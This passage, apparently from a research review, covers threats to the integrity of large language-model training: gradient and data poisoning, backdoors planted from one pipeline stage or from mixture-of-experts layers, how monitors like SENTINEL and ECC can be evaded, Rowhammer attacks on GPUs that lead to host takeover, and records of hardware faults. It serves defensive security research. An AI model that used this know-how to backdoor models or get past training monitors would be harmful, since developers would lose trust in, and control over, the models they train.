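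The theorem requires convex loss functions, which have a single bowl-shaped valley. The loss of a neural network has many valleys, and where training ends can depend on the path it takes. The theorem also covers only the final result of training, so it doesn't show whether poisoned data would move the model to the target as quickly as false gradients would.

Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, compared sending false gradients with sending poisoned images. They trained small neural networks to classify CIFAR-10 images and let the attacker adapt at every step. To make the poisoned images, they searched for images whose gradient was as close as possible to the false one. When 1% of the batch was corrupt and the server used a plain average, all the false gradients they tried cut accuracy to about 10%, which is chance for ten classes.

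Poisoned images were a weaker attack. With plain gradient descent, one type of attack made three of four runs collapse at the same 1%, but the others only slowed training slightly. With Adam, an optimizer closely related to AdamW, no attack caused a collapse. At 1%, the best accuracy fell from 67.1% to about 66.4%, and reaching it took five or six passes over the data instead of four.

Data can produce only some gradients. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, while a gradient has one for every parameter, so most gradients have no matching image. Text is presumably even more restrictive, because an attacker has to choose tokens from a fixed list and can't adjust them continuously.

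But much of the advantage of false gradients in this experiment may come from their length. A false gradient that makes up 1% of the batch has to be more than 99 times as long as an honest one to reverse the average, and a check on each contribution's length would catch that. Multi-Krum, which drops outlying gradients, stopped two of the three gradient attacks at 1%, leaving accuracy at 65%. The third attack, whose gradients stay within the spread of honest ones, still cut accuracy to 42%.

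Later theory also suggests that false gradients can do more harm than poisoned data. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) compares how much each attack can harm a model's performance on new data when the server uses a robust rule. The harm from false gradients can grow with √κ, where κ is the measure of a rule's error that Allouah and colleagues introduced. The harm from poisoned data grows with f/(n − f). For one bad replica in 128 and the lowest possible κ, √κ is 8.9% and f/(n − f) is 0.8%. Constants in the bounds could change the ratio, but the gap remains even when the attacker chooses the poisoned data as well as possible.

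An attacker who wants to degrade the model can also use poisoned data, though one replica's share may be too small to do much. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of clean and poisoned language models and measured the relative rise in perplexity, which increases as a model gets worse at predicting text. The rise Δ followed

Δ ≈ C · εᵃ

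where ε is the poisoned share of the tokens and C is a constant. If the loss depended smoothly on ε, the exponent a would be 2, and one replica in 1,000 that trained entirely on poison would raise perplexity by only about a millionth of C. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, though, and in the team's simplified mathematical model they can be below 1. In that case, small shares do disproportionate harm. Sensitivity also increased with model size. Halder and colleagues used larger poisoned shares than typical backdoor studies, so extending the curve to a single replica is a guess.

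Bagdasaryan and colleagues compared false updates with data poisoning for backdoors, which the comparisons above did not cover. In their next-word prediction experiment, with about 80,000 participants, eight attackers who sent enlarged updates reached 50% success. The paper gives two figures for how many participants data poisoning needed, 400 in one place and 2.5%, or about 2,000, in another, so it took at least 50 times as many attackers. But much of the advantage of false updates came from enlarging them a hundredfold, which a server can prevent by clipping each update.

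### What nobody has tested

One participant can plant a backdoor in a small federated model, and a few hundred poisoned documents are enough to backdoor a model with 13 billion parameters. No published experiment appears to have placed a dishonest replica among hundreds of honest ones while pretraining a language model, then checked whether the backdoor survived post-training.

Such a test wouldn't need a frontier cluster. Researchers could repeat Hu's pretraining of a 4-billion-parameter model, simulate the replicas, and let one of them supply a thousandth of each averaged gradient. If the corrupt gradients had to keep an ordinary norm, the experiment would show whether they work faster than poisoned text once clipping and AdamW have acted on the average. Repeating it with 128 and 1,000 replicas would show how much protection dilution gives. If a backdoor needed a fixed amount of poison,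 the attacker would need about eight times as many steps in the larger run. If the backdoor faded faster than one replica could reinforce it, a lone attacker would always fail above some number of replicas.

The result would still apply only to attackers who control a full replica. In the largest models, each node holds only a few layers. Ersoy and colleagues used a similar setup when they tried to plant a backdoor from a single pipeline stage.

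## Attack experiments: one pipeline stage or tensor shard

Robust aggregation works because all the replicas estimate the same loss gradient, so a rule can discard an estimate that lies far from the rest. An attacker on one node of a very large model controls only part of a replica. Each worker within a replica computes something that no other worker computes, so there are no other estimates to compare it with, and the next worker uses the result immediately.

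### What workers can compare

Suppose a training run has three replicas, A, B and C, each split into four pipeline stages and reading different text. An attacker controls the worker for stage 2 of replica B and falsifies the activations it passes to stage 3.

| Stage | Replica A | Replica B | Replica C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | correct activations, wrong gradient | correct |
| 2 | correct | corrupt | correct |
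| 3 | correct | wrong activations and gradient | correct |
| 4 | correct | wrong activations and gradient | correct |

Stages 3 and 4 of replica B compute correctly, but on bad input. In the backward pass, stage 1 receives a wrong activation gradient and uses it to compute a wrong gradient for its weights. The workers then average their gradients along each row, which spreads the error to every stage of all three replicas at a third of its size.

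The workers in column B can't check one another, because each holds different layers. Lu, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call this a lack of comparable values. The three workers in row 2 hold identical weights, but they process different text, so their activations should differ. A monitor can therefore only compare statistics of the activations, such as their typical size or the share that are positive.

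A robust rule would not repair the activations either. The median of three gradients is usable because all three estimate the same thing, but the activations come from different documents, so their median corresponds to no text. If Krum replaced replica B's activations with replica A's, stage 3 would continue with the wrong document. The developer can still apply a robust rule along the rows after the backward pass. That limits the harm to the model but doesn't identify the malicious worker, because replica B's gradient is wrong in all four stages.

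Tensor parallelism divides the work more finely. Suppose a layer has to calculate 3 + 4 = 7, and two workers calculate one term each. If the second worker sends −3 instead of 4, the result is 0, and the first worker can't detect the error because it doesn't have the weights used to calculate the second term. Averaging dilutes a data-parallel worker's error, but a tensor-parallel worker supplies a whole term of a sum, so nothing dilutes its error inside the replica. Only the matching shards in other replicas hold the same weights. According to *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025), when all replicas are divided in the same way, a shard has to synchronise its gradients only with these matching shards.

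In ordinary data parallelism, every replica stores the full optimizer state and calculates the same new weights from the same averaged gradient, so the copies should match exactly and any difference reveals an error. When the state is sharded, as in the Llama 3 run, each worker alone updates a fraction of the weights, so there is no second copy to compare. Developers accept this because sharding saves so much memory. *ZeRO* (2019), which proposed the method, gives an example with 7.5 billion parameters and 64 replicas, in which the memory needed per worker falls from 120 to 31.4 gigabytes.

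The other workers can't check the result because they have neither the averaged gradient nor the optimizer state for those weights. *Canzona* (2026) describes the same arrangement in Megatron, a widely used training library.

Closing this gap seems to require few extra resources. In the Llama 3 layout, one worker's piece of the optimizer state takes up about 0.2 gigabytes. A worker on another server could store a second copy, receive the same gradient and repeat the update, and the two results should match exactly. Poolside already has replicas that repeat one another's updates, which allows this kind of check. The check would catch a false update, but not a gradient that was already wrong when both workers received it.

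### Disrupting training from one stage

Lu and colleagues carried out the first known attack on a pipeline. They split language models across six machines and fine-tuned them while one middle stage either reversed the signs of its activations or replaced its activation gradients with random noise. They assumed that the first and last stages were honest, because those stages hold the training text and the correct answers. The table gives the perplexity (lower is better) of a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 model when the malicious stage had a 70% chance of tampering.

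| Text | No attack | False activations | False activation gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText | 40 | 2,504 | 788 |
| arXiv abstracts | 35 | 843 | 275 |
| OpenWebText | 53 | 3,226 | 2,065 |

At a probability of 30%, false activations still raised perplexity to 989 on OpenWebText, but on the abstracts the attacked model ended up slightly better than the clean one. Lu and colleagues suspect that the clean model had overfitted, or learned its training text too closely.

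The experiment shows that one malicious stage can ruin a run that has only one pipeline. It reveals little about an attacker who wants to stay hidden, because a perplexity of 2,000 is obvious. In a run with 128 replicas, one replica's loss would jump while the others stayed normal, so the operators would know which replica to inspect.

The defence that Lu and colleagues propose is more useful to a closed cluster. Each stage also holds a copy of the previous stage's layers. It receives the previous stage's input and output, recalculates the output and raises an alarm if its result differs from the one it received. A dishonest stage could report a false input that matches its false output, so every stage also sends its output two stages ahead, where the receiver can check the input that the stage in between reports. A trusted server relays the messages. After an alarm, the only suspects are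 the accused stage and the stage that raised the alarm, and the run bypasses both for that step instead of restarting it.

Lu and colleagues argue logically that these checks catch every false message from a single malicious stage, but they did not measure detection separately. With the defence, all of their finished models had lower perplexity than the same models trained without any attack, which again suggests overfitted baselines.

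The drawback is that every layer runs twice, and Dolatabadi and colleagues put the resulting speed at half that of an unprotected run. For the Llama 3 run, this would have been like losing 8,192 GPUs. A developer can make the same exact comparison with less extra computation by occasionally feeding two replicas identical data.

### A backdoor from one stage of four

Ersoy and colleagues tried to plant a backdoor without visibly harming the model. They split Llama 3.2 1B, a small model already trained as an assistant, into four stages of four layers each and fine-tuned it on questions about finance. The attacker controlled the second stage and saw neither the text nor the model's answers. Before the run, it used a public copy of the model to prepare an altered version of its stage, and during fine-tuning it moved the stage's weights towards that version.

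The team then sent the model harmful requests and had an automatic classifier judge whether the replies were safe. After fine-tuning without an attack, 80% were safe. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's earlier safety training, which may explain the other 20%. After the attack, a trigger in the prompt cut the share of safe replies to 6%. The validation loss, measured on finance text held back from training, was almost the same as in the clean run. *Backdoor in the Middle*, a summary from Gensyn, where the two lead researchers work, adds that the model behaved like the clean one when the trigger was absent.

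Safety training afterwards did not remove the backdoor, which still worked on more than 60% of the harmful prompts. A cruder attack that changed the stage all at once was much weaker. It caused a spike in the validation loss, and safety training removed the backdoor.

These results come from one small model, one fine-tuning dataset and one position in the pipeline. The safety training also used the same collection of harmful requests that the attacker used to prepare the backdoor, so broader safety training might do better or worse.

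Transfer to frontier pretraining depends on three conditions in the experiment:

- The attacker had a complete copy of the starting model. An intruder in a closed cluster can read only the layers on its own node and would have to steal the rest. In pretraining, the weights also keep changing, so a modification prepared for one version would presumably work less well on later ones.
- The attacker knew which layers its stage held. An intruder can probably work this out from the node's own software.
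- No other node held a copy of the stage. In the Llama 3 layout, 128 replicas hold each stage and refresh one another's weights at every step. A change to weights that another worker updates would last for one step at most.

The third condition makes the largest difference. Ersoy's attacker had lasting control of a quarter of the layers, or roughly 250 million weights. A compromised Llama 3 server updates nearly as many, about 200 million, but these are only 0.05% of that model and 1/128 of the weights in the layers the server holds. No experiment has tested whether a backdoor's success depends on the number of weights the attacker controls or on their share of the model.

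The experiment is much closer to a company fine-tuning a published model on a few rented servers, because anyone can download the starting model and the run may have only one replica. Ersoy and colleagues expect the attack to work in reinforcement learning too, but they tested only fine-tuning on example answers.

Gensyn warns that monitoring training metrics may offer no security against this attack. Duplicated layers would probably catch it, because an honest copy of stage 2 would keep the original weights and produce different activations. But the copy would have to calculate its own updates. If it received its weights from the stage it was checking, it would inherit the backdoor and the check would miss it.

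### Monitoring the signals between stages

Dolatabadi and colleagues at Pluralis Research, which studies how to train models on strangers' computers, designed SENTINEL as a defence that takes less computation than doing everything twice. It places trusted verifier nodes between the stages, and all activations and activation gradients pass through them. The verifiers need only ordinary processors because they calculate statistics and don't run the model.

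For each stage, a verifier keeps a running average of the activations from all replicas over roughly the last ten steps, much as momentum averages gradients. It keeps a similar average for the activation gradients.

The verifier then measures how far each worker's output is from the running average in four ways. It calculates the mean absolute difference, the distance after scaling both sets of numbers to the same mean and spread, the share of values whose sign differs, and a measure of how differently the values are distributed. Each distance Γ has its own alarm threshold, which depends on the distances that the verifier recorded over the last 100 steps. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the values below which 25%, 50% and 75% of those distances fall, the verifier flags a worker when

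|Γ − q₂| ≥ k(q₃ − q₁)

The factor k starts at 1.5, and the system adjusts it to keep false alarms rare, for example below 1%. If the quartiles are 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, then k(q₃ − q₁) is initially 0.3, and the verifier flags any worker whose distance is at least 1.3 or at most 0.7.

A worker loses its place after five violations, or immediately if a distance is extreme. A long period without violations reduces the count. When a verifier flags a worker, it warns the verifiers further along the pipeline so they don't blame honest workers for errors that came from upstream.

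The running average was essential. When the team compared workers only with the current step's average, 77% of the accusations were false, because text varies too much for a single step to show what normal behaviour looks like.

#### How well it detected attackers

Dolatabadi and colleagues summarise detection with the F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of flagged workers that were malicious) and recall R (the share of malicious workers that the system flagged).

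F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The score reaches 100% only if the system catches every attacker and makes no false accusations. The next table gives results for runs in which attackers used a mixture of methods. Lower loss is better.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Loss with attackers and SENTINEL | Loss without attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 type, 0.6 billion parameters | 83.7% | 92.3% | 87.8% | 3.831 | 3.821 |
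| Llama 4 type, 0.4 billion | 73.5% | 92.3% | 81.8% | 3.617 | 3.628 |
| DeepSeek-V3 type, 1 billion | 94.6% | 97.2% | 95.9% | 3.421 | 3.393 |
| Llama 3 type, 4 billion, 176 workers | 94.9% | 68.6% | 79.6% | 3.714 | 3.668 |

In the largest model, nearly a third of the malicious workers escaped detection, but the loss rose by only about 0.05. Across more than 75 attack set-ups, SENTINEL usually caught the attacks that did the most damage and missed weaker ones. Dolatabadi and colleagues also prove that an attacker who stays below a fixed threshold τ can shift the end point of training by at most an amount proportional to τ, as long as most workers at each stage are honest.

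Some of the missed attacks did harm training, however. In tests on the 0.6-billion-parameter model, with two of the eight workers at each stage malicious, SENTINEL scored zero against four of the twelve attacks on activation gradients. Those four attacks raised the loss from 3.82 to between 3.89 and 3.99. The largest increase is equivalent to about 19% higher perplexity, which would be serious for a frontier developer, who has no clean run for comparison. A single corrupt node among 128 replicas would have a much smaller effect, because it would supply less than 1% of each average.

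Defenses can also flag honest workers. When attackers sent outdated activations in a run with a 1.2-billion-parameter model, SENTINEL caught all of them, but 62.5% of the workers it flagged were honest. In a guarded cluster, these false alarms would waste engineers' time and remove working servers from the run.

#### Using it in a closed cluster

SENTINEL learns what normal signals look like during a warm-up period in which every worker must be honest. In the experiments, this was the first 1,000 of 5,000 steps. Volunteer projects can meet this condition by starting on their own machines and admitting outsiders later. A closed cluster meets it only if the intruder arrives after the warm-up. Otherwise the intruder's signals help set the thresholds, though one worker among 128 would have little influence on them.

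Verifier nodes would be harder to add because large clusters send data straight from one accelerator to another, and a detour through separate machines would slow this down. In the Llama 3 layout, each replica passes activations between servers after every layer, so the verifiers would have to handle far more traffic than in a simple pipeline. The receiving worker could calculate the statistics instead. One of the tests supports this idea, since 32 verifiers kept separate averages and shared them only once, at the end of the warm-up. But a corrupt receiver could accuse an honest sender, so a developer would need to confirm each accusation by recalculating the sender's output.

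The tests were also harder in some respects than the case of one corrupt node, because up to 37.5% of the workers at a stage were malicious and some tests let them act together. SENTINEL caught every attacker who knew the method and tried to imitate the running average. All of these attackers aimed to disrupt training, though. Dolatabadi and colleagues exclude backdoors, and their theorem concerns convergence, but a backdoored model can also converge.

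Ersoy's attack would probably get past SENTINEL. When a stage's weights change slowly, so do its activations, and SENTINEL's running average would follow them. With only one node per stage, the average would consist entirely of the attacker's signals.

### Expert layers and tensor shards

Many large models now use mixture-of-experts layers. In these layers, a small network called a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts, and the layer adds up their weighted outputs. Different workers often hold different experts, so here too they have no duplicate results to compare. *When MoE Meets Blockchain* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) placed ten experts of a small image classifier on ten devices, three of which falsified their results. During training, the router learned to send fewer images to the three corrupt experts, because that lowered the loss. Accuracy still fell,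 and after training the router could no longer adapt and kept using the corrupt experts.

The proposed defense has every device compute all the active experts and accept the most consistent results, which multiplies the work. The router's own adjustment would not help against a backdoor, because an expert that misbehaves only when the trigger is present doesn't raise the loss on ordinary text, so training would not steer the router away from it.

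*SAFEx* (2025) found that mixture-of-experts models rely heavily on a small set of experts to refuse harmful requests, and that disturbing those experts considerably weakened the models' ability to refuse. An intruder on a random node would hold one of these experts only by chance.

In *BadMoE*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in three open models by fine-tuning a few rarely used experts together with the attention layers. The backdoors worked on more than 98% of triggered inputs in most tests. This suggests that a backdoor doesn't need many experts, but the attacker had the whole finished model, chose which experts to change and could also alter the attention layers. An intruder on one node of a training run has none of these advantages.

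No published experiment appears to have put a malicious worker in charge of a single tensor shard. This gap matters little for the Llama 3 layout, where an attacker on one server controls all eight shards. It matters more for larger tensor groups that would span several ordinary servers, such as the 32-worker group in one example from *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism*.

The closest evidence comes from Ma and colleagues' study of defective nodes, which trained models with tensor parallelism across the accelerators of one server. They compared each faulty accelerator's results with those of a healthy counterpart before the accelerators exchanged data, because the exchange would have spread the wrong values to the other shards. On the worst node, about 3% of the values from the attention layers were wrong. On several nodes, some values were off by a factor of more than 100.

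Such errors can ruin a model. On one faulty node, the loss spiked near the end of fine-tuning, and the finished model scored zero on a question-answering test. Each faulty node trained an entire model alone, with no healthy replicas to dilute its errors, so one such node would do less damage in a frontier run.

Ma and colleagues also tried to detect the errors with checksums, adding a row of column totals to a matrix before a multiplication so that they could check the totals in the result. This did not detect the faults reliably, and the team concluded that recalculating the results may be the best option. A malicious worker can also defeat checksums by falsifying the totals to match its false result, unless another machine calculates them independently.

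## Hardware experiments: forcing errors in accelerator memory and arithmetic

The defective nodes that Ma and colleagues studied produced wrong numbers by accident. An attacker can cause errors on purpose by disturbing the memory chips that hold a GPU's data. The attack changes none of the software that attestation measures, and the attacker only needs permission to run an ordinary program on the GPU.

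### How reading one row changes another

A GPU keeps weights, gradients and activations in DRAM, memory that stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell. The cells sit in rows, and reading any cell opens its whole row. Because the charge leaks, the chip has to refresh every row regularly, at least every 32 milliseconds in the GDDR6 memory of many workstation GPUs.

Opening a row also drains a little charge from the rows next to it. If a program opens one row often enough between two refreshes, a cell in a neighbouring row can lose so much charge that its bit flips. This effect is called Rowhammer. The program reads only memory it is allowed to read, but the flipped bit may be in someone else's memory.

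*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) cites laboratory tests in which the number of row openings needed to flip a bit in a neighbouring row fell from 139,000 in DDR3 memory to 10,000 in the newer DDR4. Manufacturers responded with a defence that tracks frequently opened rows and refreshes their neighbours early, but attackers have repeatedly found access patterns that get past it.

The next protection is error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra check bits with the data. The usual kind corrects one wrong bit and detects two. A simple code that does this stores each bit four times, so 0 becomes 0000 and 1 becomes 1111. If one bit flips and the memory returns 0001, the nearest valid pattern is 0000, and the hardware restores it. With two flips, 0011 is equally close to both patterns, so the hardware can only report an error. With three flips, 0111 is closest to 1111, so the hardware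 wrongly restores 1111.

Codes in real memory need far fewer check bits but have the same weakness. NVIDIA does not publish its error-correcting code (ECC). Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, worked out its behaviour by hammering a card with ECC switched on. They concluded that the code protects 16 bytes at a time.

| Flipped bits in one 16-byte block | What the GPU does | What the operator can see |
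|---|---|---|
| One | restores the correct value and carries on | the count of corrected errors rises |
| Two | reports an error and stops every program about 10 milliseconds later | a crash, after which the card needs a reset |
| Three | may change a fourth bit and carry on | the same as for one flipped bit |

To alter data unnoticed on a card with ECC, an attacker therefore needs three flips close together.

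### From eight flips to control of the server

*GPUHammer* was the first successful Rowhammer attack on a separate graphics card. It caused eight bit flips on an RTX A6000, a workstation GPU, with ECC switched off. It caused none on an RTX 3080, a gaming card, or on an A100, a server GPU with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks memory chips.

One flip was enough to ruin a finished model. In the 16-bit format FP16, a normal number has the value

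±1.f × 2^(e − 15)

where f is the fraction and e is an exponent stored in five bits. The highest exponent bit counts for 16, so flipping it from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655. Lin and colleagues flipped this bit in five image classifiers, and accuracy fell by 56% to 80%.

The attacks of 2026 instead targeted the GPU's page tables, which record the part of memory each program may use. A bit flip in an entry can point a program at memory it does not own, and the attacker can build on this to control the whole computer. The security specialist Bruce Schneier reported in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* that two independent teams had done this with attacks named GDDRHammer and GeForge. Both worked only with the IOMMU off, which is the default in BIOS settings. The IOMMU limits which parts of the computer's memory a device can reach.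 The attack in *GPUBreach* (2026) worked with the IOMMU on but still needed ECC to be off. Two cloud providers offered such cards with ECC off by default.

*GPUThor* used a more intense access pattern and caused far more bit flips. The counts below are for the same model of card, the A6000, with ECC off.

| Attack | Flips per gigabyte | Most serious result |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | ruined finished image classifiers |
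| GeForge | 18 | control of the host with the IOMMU off |
| GPUBreach | 45 | control of the host with the IOMMU on |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | control of the host with the IOMMU off |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | control of the host with ECC on |

Even at these rates, several flips rarely land in one block. Across four models of card, Lin and colleagues found 387 blocks with two flips and two blocks with three. With ECC on, hammering four banks of memory on the A6000 caused 94 crashes and one silent error.

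The silent error was enough to take control of the host, even with the IOMMU on. Some of the crashes were also exploitable, because a program can keep using the corrupted data for the 10 milliseconds before the GPU stops, but this attack works only with the IOMMU off. Finding suitable spots in memory without triggering crashes took about four days, and the takeover took less than two minutes.

The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* states that the takeover works on all four cards with ECC enabled, but the team showed this only on the A6000. They rented the other three cards from a cloud provider that did not let them enable ECC.

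An attacker who simply hammers memory would be easy to notice in a training run. The A6000 crashed about once an hour, or 23 times a day, while the whole Llama 3 run had fewer than nine interruptions a day on 16,384 GPUs. A card that crashed that often would soon be removed from the cluster.

### The memory in frontier clusters

Large training clusters mostly use GPUs with high-bandwidth memory, such as the H100, and nobody appears to have published a Rowhammer bit flip on any of them.

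| Memory | Cards tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GDDR6 | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000 | flips on all four |
| GDDR6 | A10, L4, L40 and several newer workstation cards | none |
| GDDR6X | RTX 4090 | none |
| HBM2 | A30 | none |
| HBM2e | A100 | none |
| HBM3 | H100 | no published test on a GPU |

These failures don't prove that the memory is safe. *GPUThor* tested the other cards with patterns developed for one generation of GDDR6, and it notes that a more sophisticated pattern may be enough to defeat a different built-in defence.

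*Read Disturbance in High Bandwidth Memory* (2023) tested six HBM2 chips in a laboratory and found bit flips in them. It also worked out how one chip's hidden defence operated and found a practical way round it. The researchers controlled the chips directly, but an attacker on a GPU has to send every request through the GPU's caches and memory controller.

According to the GPUHammer project's website, the H100 is "currently" not affected. HBM3 also has ECC inside the memory chip, in addition to the GPU's own. Lin and colleagues expect this to hide errors but not to stop several flips at once, because researchers have already defeated similar protection in DDR5 memory. They also argue that server GPUs from the A100 onwards remain open to takeover if an attacker can cause three flips in a block. So far, nobody has reported a flip on an A100.

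NVIDIA first responded to *GPUHammer* by urging customers to enable ECC (The Hacker News, 2025). NVIDIA's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and its successor, Blackwell, turn on in-memory ECC automatically, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*.

NVIDIA changed its advice in August 2026, after *GPUThor*. According to a summary by OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing power for research, NVIDIA now advises customers to combine ECC with IOMMU protection, watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, review who shares a GPU, and use data-centre products where they need higher assurance. A driver update alone does not fix the problem. NVIDIA reported no bit flips on cards with GDDR6X or HBM2e, according to The Next Web.

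A jump in the GPU's count of corrected memory errors can reveal an attack, but Lin and colleagues found that the count largely stops rising after a few thousand errors. The GPU retires a damaged memory row only after an error it can't correct, so a silent error leaves no retirement record.

### Finished models and models in training

*GPUHammer* damaged models that had already finished training. A finished model's weights stay in the same place in memory and nothing rewrites them, so one bit flip affects every answer until someone reloads the model. During training, the effect depends on where the flip lands, and the Llama 3 layout has several possibilities.

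A flipped activation, or a flip in a weight that another worker updates, affects one replica for one step at most. The most exposed numbers are the weights that the worker updates itself and sends to all other replicas. AdamW moves each weight only slightly per step, so training would take a very long time to bring a weight of 655 back to 0.01. But such a large value would probably disturb the loss in every replica at once, and the operators could restore a saved copy. A flip in the last bits of the fraction would probably go unnoticed and do almost nothing.

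A hidden backdoor needs many small changes that work together. Rowhammer is poorly suited to making them because it flips bits only in weak memory cells. An attacker can influence which data those cells hold but not which cells are weak. Training also keeps replacing that data.

*FooBaR* (2021) forced errors into some activations of tiny image classifiers during training. The trained networks still classified ordinary images well, but they had a weakness that the attacker could exploit with specially prepared inputs, without touching the hardware again. Training ran on one machine, so there were no honest replicas to dilute the errors. No published experiment appears to have used Rowhammer to plant a backdoor in a language model during training.

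The page-table attacks matter more for a training cluster. An attacker who uses a few flips to gain control of a server can then write any number into its gradients or weights without further flips. The attack could start with a malicious package that a training script loads, since the script's code runs on the GPU. The server must have a vulnerable card, though, and no published result shows that the H100 is vulnerable.

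### Real defects and the paths they start

Accidental errors are better studied. In tests by Ma and colleagues, the weights on most faulty nodes drifted from those of the healthy run at a similar speed, although some nodes made errors millions of times more often than others. On one node, nothing went wrong for 450 steps, and then the weights diverged quickly. They conclude that an error mainly pushes training onto a different path, and that the shape of the loss function determines how fast the paths separate.

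A faulty node can change the path of training without making the final model worse. The team fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on several question-answering tasks and compared the answers with those from the healthy node. In one test, changing the order of the training data on a healthy node changed 6.7% of the answers. Models from most faulty nodes differed no more than that and scored about as well as the healthy node's model. The exception was the run that a late loss spike ruined.

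Checking for errors more often also made some of them disappear. One node's gradients were wrong at every step when the team compared results once per step, but the node almost never produced an error when they compared results after every part of a layer. The frequent comparisons kept the chips less busy, and the defect appeared mainly under heavy load. A developer who takes a suspect machine out of the run and tests it under light load could therefore find nothing wrong.

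The study had only 15 faulty nodes, and the pretraining runs were short. Ma and colleagues saw no loss spikes in pretraining, but they suggest that a longer run or a larger model might have produced some.

### Thousands of simulated defects

Because broken chips are scarce, *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) simulated faults using the circuit design of NVIDIA's H100, which was available because several of the researchers work at the company. They simulated stuck circuits and recorded which bits came out wrong, collecting over 6,000 error patterns. They then took patterns that had escaped the chip's own checks and replayed them in real training runs on 16 H100s, with only one GPU making errors.

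They completed 7,664 pretraining runs of GPT-2 models with 124 million and 355 million parameters. Each run had a fixed probability, from 0.1% to 100%, that the defect would cause an error at a given step. The results fell into four groups, which included both errors that faded and lasting damage, as in *TrainSDC* and the study by Altenbernd and Wiesner.

| Outcome | What happens to the loss | Does it produce invalid numbers? |
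|---|---|---|
| Spike and recovery | jumps briefly and returns to normal | occasionally |
| Spike and degradation | rises and does not recover | often |
| Silent degradation | settles somewhat above normal | no |
| Gradual drift | looks normal while the weights move away | no |

The last column matters because training software commonly skips an update when the loss is NaN ("not a number", the result of an invalid calculation) or infinite. This check prevented many crashes in the FP16 runs, but it misses errors that leave the loss finite.

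The number format had a strong effect. FP16 and BF16 both use 16 bits, but BF16 uses more of them for the exponent, giving it a wider range and less precision. FP8 uses eight bits. The next table shows the smaller model's results. Perplexity counts as unchanged if it stays within 1% of the fault-free value, because fault-free runs differ from one another by up to that much.

| Format | Perplexity unchanged | Perplexity changed | Crashed |
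|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 72.3% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| BF16 | 66.8% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| FP8 | 57.6% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

Tyagi and colleagues describe FP8 as the most resilient format because its final results varied least, but it also crashed most often. That is a reasonable trade for a developer worried about hidden damage, because a crash reveals the fault and loses only the steps run since the last saved copy. The larger model had more hidden damage in FP16, where perplexity changed in 13.8% of runs.

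The team chose the error rates and tested each one separately, so these percentages do not show how dangerous a typical defective GPU is. Errors at 1% of steps or fewer did not measurably change perplexity, and damage appeared from 5% upwards. FP16 runs with an error at every step had a median perplexity of 28.58, compared with 28.54 without faults, but the worst 5% of those faulty runs ended at 192 or higher. Errors that began early in training did more harm than later ones.

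The damage also depended on where the error occurred. Wrong weight gradients did little damage, which Tyagi and colleagues attribute to momentum and to averaging over the 16 GPUs. Wrong activations and activation gradients did much more, because they spread through the faulty GPU's later calculations before any averaging. A corrupt pipeline worker controls these same kinds of values. Averaging also gives no protection once an error becomes NaN, because any sum that includes a NaN is itself NaN.

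Tyagi and colleagues gave some of the larger models two language-understanding tests. Models that had recovered from loss spikes, or had drifted with no visible change in loss, scored lower than models trained without faults, so a normal loss did not guarantee an undamaged model. This result is less reassuring than that of Ma's fine-tuning tests, possibly because Tyagi's models trained from scratch and were exposed to errors for longer. Models of this size score poorly on such tests even without faults, so small drops are hard to interpret.

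### Random errors and chosen errors

Most random errors in these experiments either faded or became visible, but this says little about an attacker's errors. The difference can be calculated for a simplified case. Suppose an error is 5% as long as the true gradient, about the worst that Ma and colleagues measured, and points in a random direction. In a model with d parameters, its typical component along any one direction is

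0.05 / √d

of the gradient's length. For Llama 3 405B, that is roughly 0.00000008. An attacker can put the whole 0.05 into the direction that builds a backdoor, which is 636,000 times as much, and do so again at the next step. Averaging over 128 replicas shrinks both errors equally and leaves the ratio unchanged.

Errors from real defects are partly systematic. In the *LLM-PRISM* simulations, a stuck circuit often corrupted the same bit position repeatedly, and the weights moved steadily away from those of the healthy run. A defect can therefore be as persistent as an attacker. But it acts on whatever data the GPU is processing, so there is no reason to expect its errors to add up to a particular behaviour.

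Researchers could use Tyagi's software to test what an attacker would achieve with errors no larger than those of a real defect. They would replace the recorded error patterns with errors of the same size and frequency that all push the model towards a backdoor.

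## Field records: how production training clusters catch a faulty worker

Operators of large clusters constantly search for defective processors, and several developers have published their records since 2023. Each defective processor was a worker that sent wrong numbers during a real training run, so the records show how often monitoring catches such a worker and how much effort that takes.

### How often hardware corrupts a run

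The oldest figures are Google's estimate for its first Gemini models, in *Gemini* (2023), and Meta's count for Llama 3, which averages one interruption every nine days. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) and *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* give newer figures. In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (2026), Lei, Zheng and colleagues at ByteDance counted the incidents that a monitoring system named AEGIS detected.

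| Run | Published | Size | Corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Gemini models | 2023 | a large fleet of Google's TPU chips | one event expected every week or two |
| Llama 3 405B | 2024 | 16,384 GPUs | 6 interruptions in 54 days |
| Gemini 2.5 | 2025 | several pods of 8,960 TPUs | about 0.015% of steps |
| A recurring training job | 2026 | about 32,000 GPUs | 37 interruptions, 5.5% of the total |
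| ByteDance's training jobs | 2026 | around 10,000 GPUs | 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours |

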